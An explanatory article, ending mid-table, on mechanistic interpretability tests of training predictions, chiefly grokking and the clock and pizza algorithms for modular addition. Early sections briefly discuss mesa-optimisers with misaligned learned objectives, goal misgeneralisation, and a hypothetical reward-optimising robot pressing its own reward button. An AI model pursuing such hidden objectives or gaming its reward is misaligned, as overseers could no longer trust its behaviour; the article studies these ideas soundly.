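# Cases where looking inside neural networks tested predictions about what training would produce

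## Predictions from training and evidence from inside a network

Neural networks, the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence, follow rules that nobody writes down. Developers choose a task, some data and a training procedure, and the procedure sets millions or billions of numbers. People then have to find out what those numbers compute. Many researchers have tried to predict this from the training. They reason, for instance, that a program selected for high reward will pursue reward, or that a program trained only on text can learn only patterns in text. Others have since tested such predictions by examining trained networks. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the field's name to the causal mechanisms that philosophers and psychologists look for in explanations.

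### Weights, activations, loss and reward

A network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear steps in between. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they stay the same after training. The activations are the intermediate results, which change with every input. Most networks have layers, each of which computes its activations from those of the layer before. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation.

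Training usually starts from random weights. Developers choose a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient, computed with calculus, measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. For example, suppose a network has one weight, 3, which multiplies its input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 10, the output of 6 misses by 4, and the squared loss is 16. The gradient is −16, so increasing the weight slightly would lower the loss. Subtracting 0.01 times the gradient raises the weight to 3.16 and lowers the loss to about 13.5. Real training repeats this step many times, updating all the weights at once.

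In reinforcement learning, the network (called a "policy" because it picks actions) controls an agent in a game or other environment. A numerical reward scores the results, since there is no right answer to compare them with. The common policy-gradient methods change the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. The reward is used to compute these changes, but it need not appear anywhere in the finished network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that once training stops, the agent's actions depend on whatever algorithm training produced, and no longer on the training objective.

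### Explaining by history and explaining by parts

Philosophers distinguish etiological explanations, which describe how a thing came to be the way it is, from constitutive explanations, which describe how its present parts produce what it does. An etiological explanation of a clock might describe how the clockmaker threw out designs that ran slow, while a constitutive one would describe the gears. Both can be true of the same clock, but the clockmaker's standards aren't enough to work out how many teeth a wheel has.

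Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, describe a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies component parts, how they interact, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. They add that just looking at a language model's learning objective, architecture or raw weights won't reveal how it performs its tasks. Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to show that whether a system runs an optimisation depends on what happens inside it. Somebody optimised the cap to keep water in, and it does, but the cap doesn't optimise anything itself.

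Behaviour doesn't reliably show what a network has learned either. Millière and Buckner discuss a 2023 case in which Kosinski found that the language model GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard tests of understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. Ullman then made small changes to the test stories without changing the inference they required, and performance fell sharply. The original scores were consistent with a model that tracks beliefs, but also with one that had absorbed many similar stories.

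A training-based prediction is a claim about what a network has learned, inferred from its training data, objective, architecture or optimiser rather than from its internals. A mechanistic finding is a claim about how a trained network produces its outputs, supported by measuring or changing its weights or activations. Little work has connected the two. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability research has mostly described the mechanisms found in trained networks, and has left open how and why those mechanisms form.

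### What people expect training to produce

The plainest expectation is that a policy selected for reward will come to aim at reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, set this view out in order to reject it, and he collected phrasings of it from standard texts, including a textbook's statement that the learner maps situations to actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". His definition makes the claim testable. A reward optimiser reliably prefers reward with the task undone to the task done without reward. A cleaning robot of that sort would press its own reward button and leave the rubbish on the floor. (Exploiting a loophole in a badly specified task is not enough to qualify.)

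Some mathematics supports the expectation, since certain learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume an agent that explores everything, and that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He also thinks the selection argument proves too much. It would imply that creatures optimise for genetic fitness because evolution selected for it, and they don't. And if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, he argues, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal, so reward-seekers have no advantage. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without a model of the environment.

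Hubinger and colleagues ask when training will produce a network that itself carries out a search. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses is the mesa-objective, which only has to agree with the training objective on the training data. They give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may head for either, because nothing in its training separated doors from red things. If it competently goes for the red things, people call that goal misgeneralisation.

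They expect search mostly where situations are many and varied, and they offer a small model of why. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. A network able to do x bits of search while it runs costs f(x) bits to find, and the remaining bits go into tuning, divided among the N situations. Each situation then gets

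(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in all, and training should favour the x that makes this largest. To put invented numbers in, let P be 100, and let 5 bits of search cost 40. With two situations, each gets 50 bits without search and 35 with it. With twenty, each gets 5 without search and 8 with it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and they raise a difficulty of their own: gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may never reach a good search algorithm if all the half-built versions perform badly. Where search doesn't pay, they expect a collection of heuristics, meaning learned rules that each work in a limited range of inputs.

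Shard theory starts with the effect of a single reward on a network. Turner says reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If people reward a robot for binning rubbish, training strengthens its routines for recognising and picking up rubbish, but doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward unless they were already there. Udell and Noosphere89, in an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, define shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations". Under this theory, we would expect one agent to have several goals, each of which becomes active in contexts like those where it earned reward. In the maze with blue doors, a shard theorist wouldn't be surprised to find one computation that steers the agent towards red things and another that steers it towards doors, with the surroundings determining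 which has the stronger effect.

For language models, the dispute is over what a network can learn from text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate. They imagine an octopus that taps the cable between two English speakers on separate islands and learns to predict their replies. It can pass for one of them in small talk, but when the other is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

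That argument is close to a broader claim that next-word training yields only surface statistics, meaning regularities among the observed words or symbols that a network can use without representing the process behind them. But the two claims differ. Bender and Koller accept that networks learn a good deal of grammatical structure from text, and a network could represent the process behind its data without having any information about anyone's intentions. However, they also extend their argument to a model trained on Java code without examples of programs running, and they define a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs. This definition doesn't involve intentions, so the extended argument is much closer to something one could check inside a network.

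The opposing expectation is that the network learns a world model, an internal representation of the state of the process that generates the data, and uses it to produce its output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the general argument that training data inherit structure from the world, and that a model generalises to unseen data to the extent that it learns or approximates that structure. Records of a board game make a convenient test because the board determines which moves are legal but never appears in the list of moves.

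The last expectation is that optimisers favour simple solutions. Hubinger and colleagues name some sources of this bias: explicit penalties on the weights, architectures that reuse the same weights in several places, and a tendency of networks to fit simple functions even without a penalty. A general method for solving mazes takes fewer words to describe than a long route through one particular maze, so a strong enough bias towards short descriptions could produce the general method from training on a single maze. But simplicity can be measured in different ways, and the paper notes that a penalty on description length favours search, while a penalty on running time favours ready-made heuristics. Unless a forecaster specifies the measure, almost any mechanism can look simple once someone has found it.

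### How researchers look inside

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Reverse engineering breaks a network into parts to find out what each part does. Concept-based work starts with a concept and looks for the parts that correspond to it, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's activations. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations.

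Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations of a network that processes board game moves encode whether a certain square is occupied. She records two activations in each of four positions. They are (3, 1) and (4, 2) when the square is occupied, and (1, 3) and (0, 2) when it is empty. A probe with weights +1 and −1 gives a sum of 2 for both occupied cases and −2 for both empty ones, so the sign of the sum separates them. In a fifth position the activations are (5, 2) and the sum is 3, so the probe classifies the square as occupied. If such classifications are correct across many positions that weren't used to fit the probe, the activations contain information about whether the square is occupied.

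A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Every later layer might ignore the activations the probe reads, and the probe would score just as well. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the property. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may hold it in a form that no weighted sum picks out. If a more powerful probe then succeeds, it may have done the computation itself.

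To find out what the network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. In the example, the two activations average (2, 2) over the first four positions. If fixing them at these averages makes the network start proposing moves onto occupied squares, its play depended on them. Ablation can be misleading, though. A value that never occurs in normal operation can disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the square, and an ablation may have no effect only because another component does the same job.

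Activation patching, which some papers call resampling, replaces activations with those from another input. Suppose a network gives a move onto a certain square a 5% probability in position A, where the square has a piece on it, and 65% in position B, which differs only in that the square is empty. The researcher runs the network on A but overwrites two activations with their values from B, and the probability rises to 55%. Those two activations therefore account for 50 of the 60 percentage points between the positions. The rest presumably reaches the output by another route. This inference depends on the positions differing in only one way. If B also had the other player to move, the patch would carry that difference too, and the researcher couldn't tell which difference raised the probability.

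Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Harding, set three conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation of some property. The pattern must carry information about the property, removing that information must hurt performance, and patching in the wrong information must be able to make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. A probe tests only the first condition.

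Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining by adding to its activations or overwriting them. A researcher might take the average difference in activations between polite and rude texts and add it while a language model writes. If the text turns polite, shifting activations in that direction is enough to change behaviour. This does not show that the model relies on that direction without steering, and a large shift can drive activations to values they never otherwise take.

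The most ambitious method is to work out from the weights what the parts of a network compute, write the steps down as an algorithm, and derive the network's outputs from it. If this succeeds, the algorithm can predict outputs for inputs nobody has tried. Success is rare because networks are hard to divide into parts with separate functions. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, do the same. Even an algorithm that reproduces the outputs may not be the one the network uses, since different procedures can give identical answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want the intermediate steps to match the network's activations, layer by layer. How close the match must be depends on the purpose. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, while a guarantee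 about its safety needs a much closer match.

### Judging a prediction

It matters a good deal whether someone made a prediction before anyone saw the result. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by a method researchers understood only in retrospect. An explanation of why training favoured that method may be correct, but the result could not have proved it wrong, because the explanation came afterwards.

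A prediction also has to differ from its rivals about the network being studied. If every door is red, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red objects behave alike and score the same. Evidence from inside the network is needed only if behaviour hasn't already settled the point. In a maze with blue doors, one can tell the two agents apart by watching where they go. But Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve from the one it actually uses in a search, and watching an agent walk to a red object doesn't show that it searched for anything.

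Each prediction gets one of four verdicts. It is *confirmed* when researchers find the mechanism it described and show, by changing that mechanism, that the network's outputs depend on it. It is *overturned* when they find a mechanism it ruled out, or when a method capable of finding the predicted mechanism fails to find it. It is *refined* when it was broadly right but missed or got wrong something important, such as the form of a representation or the conditions under which it appears. It is *untested* when the experiments couldn't have distinguished it from rival predictions, or when the network is outside its scope. For example, Turner's prediction doesn't cover agents trained without policy gradients.

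Some of these predictions are easier to refute than others. A single clear counterexample would refute the claim that no system trained on form alone can learn meaning. The claim that optimisers favour simple solutions describes a tendency, so one network can illustrate it but can't establish or refute it.

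## The algorithm a small transformer learned for modular addition

Modular addition is the clock-face arithmetic that Sharkey and colleagues mention. The sum of a and b modulo p is their ordinary sum, minus p if that sum is at least p. On a clock, where p is 12, nine plus five makes two. The task is exact, and a network that learns it can be small enough for researchers to work out nearly everything it computes.

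### Learning long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in the gaps in tables of operations such as addition, subtraction and division modulo 97. Each number was a single symbol rather than a string of digits, and nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. To such a network, adding modulo 96 and multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo 97 are the same task, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other.

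They trained on part of each table and tested on the rest. In their most striking run, on division with half the table for training, the network got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after about a million. They named this late rise grokking.

The delay between memorising the training examples and generalising depended on how much of the table the network was trained on. With a large share, training and test accuracy rose together. On a table of permutations, when the network had about 25 to 30% of the entries, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks memorised the training examples but never generalised within the training time, even with 95% of the table.

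### What people expected

One expectation was that the network would keep a lookup table. Power and colleagues' transformers had about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols, and the division run had fewer than 5,000 training examples, so the network had room to store every example. Millidge (2022) writes in *Grokking Grokking* that standard statistical learning theory would predict "a dismal future of eternal overfitting", in which the network fits its training examples but never gets the others right.

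Millidge suggested that the network finds a general solution by chance. A large network has a vast connected region of weight settings that all fit the training data perfectly. Once training reaches this region, noise in the gradient moves the weights around it at random. Most of the region generalises badly, but the weights eventually drift into a part that generalises well, and test accuracy jumps. He calls these intuitions speculative, but they can be tested. If they are right, the network shouldn't contain a steadily improving version of the general solution while its weights are still drifting at random.

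The opposite expectation, that the solution builds up gradually, came from work on another task. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied networks that receive a string of bits and must output whether a few secretly chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. Accuracy on this task also jumps suddenly, but their analysis showed that training continually amplifies the right solution, and that the usual measures of loss and error don't show this progress. Their result suggested that grokking might work the same way.

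Nobody had predicted the particular algorithm. Power and colleagues had found a hint of it when they plotted some of the learned weights for modular addition and saw the numbers arranged in a circle. But a person asked to guess would probably have named the schoolbook method of adding and then subtracting p if necessary.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what the network does instead. They trained a single-layer transformer to compute a + b modulo 113. The input is a, b and an equals sign. The output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest-scoring one counts as the network's answer. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested on the rest.

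The algorithm treats the numbers from 0 to 112 as points evenly spaced around a circle. The number a sits a/113 of a full turn from 0, and adding b means turning by a further b/113. A total of 113 is a complete turn, which leads back to 0, so no separate step is needed to subtract 113. The network uses several such circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at ka/113 of a turn, so counting from 0 up to 113 goes round k times.

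The network first converts a and b into positions on these circles. For each frequency it uses, it obtains the cosine and sine of the angles

A = 2πka/p and B = 2πkb/p.

This needs no calculation because each symbol has its own list of learned weights (its embedding), which can store the right values.

Next it combines the two positions into the position of a + b, using the identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

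sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

The products are the hard part, since a network mostly takes weighted sums. This one computes them in two ways. An attention head multiplies the weight it gives to a position by the content it reads there, and both can vary with the input. The layer's 512 neurons produce the remaining products. Each neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and this nonlinearity is enough to approximate a product. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda, 2022), the first write-up of the work, gives the example of a neuron that receives 0.5 + cos A + cos B and outputs roughly 0.71 + 0.70 cos A + 0.70 cos B + 0.43 cos A cos B. Later weights can cancel the terms that the algorithm doesn't need.

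Finally, the network compares the position of a + b with that of every candidate answer c. Writing C for 2πkc/p, it computes

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

For any given c, cos C and sin C are constants, so this step is only a weighted sum with those constants as weights. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b and c are at the same place on the circle. Adding up the frequencies gives

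score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

except that in the real network each frequency has its own multiplier.

For example, when p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, while 6 has cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. The identities give a cosine of (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22 and a sine of (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97. This is the point two sevenths of the way round the circle, which represents 2, so the calculation reaches the answer without first computing 3 + 6 = 9. The candidate answers then score as follows.

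| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers with frequency 1 alone, and 1.60 higher with both frequencies. Part of that increase comes from the top score doubling, but the margin more than quadruples because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other.

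With 113 possible answers, a single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from the highest-scoring wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding that frequency rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.961 at frequency 35, but its score at frequency 52 is negative.

### Evidence that the network works this way

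The first sign of the algorithm was that everything in the network was periodic. One can write any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus a sum of waves with frequencies from 1 to 56, and a list with no pattern needs all of them. Nanda and colleagues found that the learned embedding used only six. The rest of the network used five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they call the key frequencies. Nanda writes that he doesn't know why the embedding contains the sixth. By itself, this periodicity is not much better evidence than a successful probe.

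They therefore checked whether the later parts of the network do what the algorithm requires. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores should contain only ten patterns, the cosine and sine of C at each key frequency. Subtracting these ten from the weights left a remainder less than 0.55% of the original size. Each pattern is multiplied by a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, which should be proportional to cos(A + B) or sin(A + B) at the same frequency. Those functions accounted for 93 to 98% of the variance in the sums. A formula with five adjustable multipliers, one per key frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million scores across all inputs and answers.

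Individual neurons also fit the pattern, though less completely. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variance.

The strongest evidence came from ablation. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. This made no practical difference, because the network was already answering every question correctly with a loss below one millionth, but it shows that the other frequencies contributed only noise. Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from the formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that the last weights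 use raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers.

Four more runs from other random starting weights produced the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies. Networks also learned it with two layers, with other amounts of training data, and with p = 53 or 109. In most of the single-layer networks trained with weight decay, the formula accounted for over 90% of the variance in the scores, but in one, trained on 80% of the pairs, it accounted for only 64%. The formula also fit less closely in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

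This explanation meets a demanding standard because it matches the networks' intermediate steps as well as their outputs. It is specific to what these networks learned, and other networks solve the same task by related but different methods. Theoretical papers such as *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derive why training produces waves.

### Watching the algorithm form

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they defined two measures to look for it earlier in training, when the network still failed on new pairs.

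*Restricted loss* is the loss after keeping only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the scores. It is low if the Fourier algorithm alone gives good answers. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. A memorised table should be spread over all frequencies, so removing the five key ones should barely affect it. Excluded loss is therefore low while the network relies on memorisation and rises as it comes to rely on the algorithm.

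In the main run, training went through three phases. Each epoch (one pass through the training data) in this run updated the weights once.

- **Memorisation, epochs 0 to 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fell together, while test loss and restricted loss stayed high. The network fitted its examples without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training and test loss were flat, so from outside nothing seemed to happen. Inside, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The sum of the squared weights fell too.
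- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss suddenly dropped. Restricted loss kept falling, excluded loss levelled off, and the sum of the squared weights fell sharply as the network lost its memorised answers.

The jump in accuracy therefore came after the algorithm had formed. Until the jump, the memorised part was still contributing to the scores, and its contributions were wrong on new pairs.

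Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that weights that do little to reduce the loss shrink towards zero. For the same training loss, the Fourier algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised table. Without weight decay, their networks continued to rely on memorisation, and excluded loss never rose. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights could not.

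This fits the effect of the amount of training data, since a memorised table grows with every example while the algorithm stays the same size. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised at once. Those trained on 30 to 50% grokked, generalising only after a delay, and those trained on 10 or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With p = 401, networks trained on 30% of the pairs, or about 48,000 examples, also generalised without a delay.

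It is less clear why the algorithm starts growing while the memorised table still handles every training example. Nanda's first write-up offers an explanation that he labels speculative. After memorisation, the pressure to lower the loss and the pressure to shrink the weights roughly balance, but both favour any change that stores the same answers with smaller weights. For example, the network could halve the table by using the fact that a + b equals b + a. A series of such changes could take the network from the table to the algorithm without raising the training loss.

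The case also bears on the claim that optimisers favour simple solutions. The networks moved towards the Fourier algorithm, which is the simpler one when simplicity is measured by the sum of the squared weights. The schoolbook method takes far fewer words to describe, but it relies on knowing which numbers are larger, and a network that receives 113 unrelated symbols would first have to learn their order.

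### How the expectations fared

A lookup table doesn't explain networks that grok, because a pure table has no answers for pairs it never stored, and these networks answered nearly all of those pairs correctly. This was clear without looking inside them. A lookup table does describe the first phase of their training, and it still describes networks with too little data or no regularisation. Looking inside showed that the table and the general algorithm coexist for thousands of epochs.

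The results also overturn the idea that the network stumbles on a solution through a long random walk. Nanda wrote that the smooth growth of the algorithm "disproves" it. The training method supports him, because each update used the whole training set, so there was no sampling noise to move the weights randomly, and the networks still grokked. Later theory also describes a directed process. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) argues that after memorisation, training in effect shrinks the weights while holding the training loss at zero, and proves this for the limit of infinitesimally small steps and weight decay.

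This verdict has two gaps. The first is that Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, so it fits Millidge's picture of aimless wandering better than any network Nanda examined. Nanda and colleagues speculate that sudden instabilities during such runs have the same effect as weight decay, but they didn't examine a network trained this way. The second gap is that luck may matter at the start of training. Nanda thinks the random initial weights probably contain faint pieces of the algorithm, which training then strengthens, and he cites Eric Michaud's finding that the initial embedding already looks somewhat circular when viewed along the right directions. In a reply to a reader, he concedes that the evidence is fairly weak, since it's hard to tell whether a piece was there from the beginning or arose by chance in the first 200 steps.

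Both progress measures confirm that the mechanism builds up gradually, and they are good evidence because they are calculated by removing part of it and measuring the effect. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) suggests that the mechanism starts to form even earlier. It examined networks without attention, some that had memorised their examples but not yet generalised, and others whose training answers contained so many errors that they never generalised. It reports that their weights already formed waves with nearly the right alignment. Idealised networks built from those alignments reached 95.8% accuracy, while the originals scored 0.40%. The higher figure partly reflects the researchers' help, because they knew what form the solution should take and replaced ragged waves with clean ones. But the clean waves would not have worked without the alignments, which came from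 the trained networks.

*Where Grokking Happens* (2026) found that, in the small transformers it studied, the parts that matter after grokking were already largely in use at memorisation, but the way they encoded the numbers changed. If that holds generally, "cleanup" is a slightly misleading name, because it suggests that the network switches from one module to another. The paper finds no such switch, though it warns against treating its account as a law for all architectures.

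### Beyond one layer and an exact task

The algorithm also appears in other kinds of network. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained a transformer and two networks without attention on addition modulo 97. Five frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the embedding's strength in the transformer and about 75% in the other two networks, though one of the transformer's five was a constant. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures, at least in the simplified setting where each number always has the same picture.

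Grokking also occurs in networks that don't use this algorithm, so a late rise in accuracy doesn't show that a network uses waves. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. They trace it to how training loss and test loss each depend on the overall size of the weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression.

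This work doesn't show that researchers could recover a large model's algorithms in the same way. Modular addition has a single right answer for every input and a compact mathematical structure, and one circuit solves it. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and larger circuits on much harder tasks, and that analysing even this small network took a lot of manual work. They hope that understanding small models will help researchers recognise fragments of similar mechanisms in larger ones.

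Computing restricted loss, one of the progress measures, at epoch 5,000 requires knowing the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the finished network. Testing all 56 frequencies would avoid this, but researchers would first have to learn from some other network that they should test frequencies. The measures also improve steadily before the jump without indicating when it will come. Someone watching a new model on a new task would therefore have no measure to track and no threshold for predicting a jump. Nanda and colleagues consider it an open question whether all the sophisticated behaviour of large models has an explanation that people could understand.

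## Other learned algorithms for addition and group operations, and how far theory predicts them

Nanda and colleagues found the Fourier algorithm in repeated training runs, which fits the universality hypothesis, the idea that the task determines which mechanism training produces. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which similar training gives every network the same parts, from a weak form, in which networks share underlying principles but the parts that carry them out vary somewhat arbitrarily. Which form holds matters for Nanda and colleagues' hope that small models will help explain larger ones.

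### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some learned to add angles as Nanda's networks did, a method the researchers call the clock algorithm. Others learned a method that nobody had described before, which the researchers call the pizza algorithm.

A pizza network also starts by placing both numbers on a circle, but then it averages the two points to get their midpoint. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 2, 12 and 3, 11 and 4, 10 and 5, 9 and 6, and 8 and 7 add up to 3 modulo 12. Their midpoints lie on a single line through the centre, which crosses the rim halfway between 1 and 2 and halfway between 7 and 8. Pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on another line, 15 degrees further round. The network can therefore find the sum by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The area closest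 to each line looks like a pair of thin pizza slices.

With A and B as the angles of a and b, the midpoint has the coordinates

cos((A − B)/2) · cos((A + B)/2) and cos((A − B)/2) · sin((A + B)/2).

The line it lies on depends on the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference. To get from half the angle to the whole angle, the network can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t (the error never exceeds 0.17). Absolute values are easy to compute, since two neurons that receive x and −x, and output zero for negative inputs, add up to |x|. The score for a candidate answer c is then approximately

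|cos((A − B)/2)| · cos(A + B − C),

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends only on a − b.

On the clock face, 1 + 2 and 11 + 4 both make 3, but the factor is 0.97 for the first pair and 0.26 for the second. The right answer therefore outscores the next-best answers by 0.13 for the first pair but only 0.03 for the second. For 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 the factor is zero. Both midpoints fall on the centre of the clock, so the network can't use this circle to tell that one sum is 8 and the other 10. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still get low scores. Using several circles with different frequencies helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

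Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to weigh every position equally. In the network with fixed attention, the right answer's score depended strongly on a − b. When they kept only one circle of its embedding, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%. Its accuracy was 33% with one circle, dropping to zero at certain values of a − b, and 91% with three circles. The standard transformer answered everything correctly with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle didn't depend on a − b.

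Zhong and colleagues mixed learned and fixed attention in varying proportions to find out what moves a network from one algorithm to the other. Networks with mostly learned attention used the clock and those with mostly fixed attention used the pizza, with a sharp change in between. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention before they used the clock. The researchers explain this by the operations each algorithm requires. The clock has to multiply the two inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which the neurons can compute. Widening a network makes its layers of neurons more capable but barely improves its attention.

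All these networks reached 100% accuracy on the same task, so the task alone doesn't determine the mechanism. This contradicts strong universality, at least if "similar training" allows for changes in attention and width. The networks also learned more than two algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and about 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks for later work.

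### Representations or cosets

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, a member that changes nothing, and an inverse for every member that undoes it. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after another, where the order matters. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer to predict the result ab from two rearrangements a and b. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion about the algorithm the networks learned.

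The two accounts are easier to follow on S3, the group of all six rearrangements of three objects. If the objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every rearrangement is either a rotation of the triangle (by 0, 120 or 240 degrees) or a flip that swaps two corners. A 2×2 matrix describes each motion, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing one motion after the other. Such an assignment of matrices is a representation. A simpler one, the sign representation, assigns +1 to the rotations and −1 to the flips.

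Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them to get the matrix for ab. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c and takes the trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. If c is right, the inverse undoes ab and leaves the identity matrix, which represents "no change" and has the largest trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure becomes the Fourier algorithm.

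Stander and colleagues' account starts from a subgroup, such as the rearrangements that leave object 1 where it is. Its cosets sort the rearrangements by where they send object 1, giving three cosets of two members in S3 and five cosets of 24 in S5. Sorting them by which object ends up in place 1 also gives cosets. Suppose the network must determine whether doing b and then a moves object 1 to place 3. b moves object 1 to some place, and a moves the object in some place to place 3. The answer is yes if those two places are the same.

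A single neuron can make this comparison. It receives one number that depends on where b puts object 1 and another that depends on which place's contents a moves to place 3. The two numbers cancel when the places match. In S5, the numbers are typically 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. A positive total therefore means that object 1 does not end up in place 3. A negative total means the same, but the neuron produces no output for it, just as for a match, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect those mismatches. Together, the comparisons for all 25 combinations of object and place in S5 identify the right answer.

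These accounts are hard to tell apart from the network's outputs. In S3, the scores compare as follows.

| How c differs from the right answer | Trace | Objects that c and ab send to the same place |
|---|---|---|
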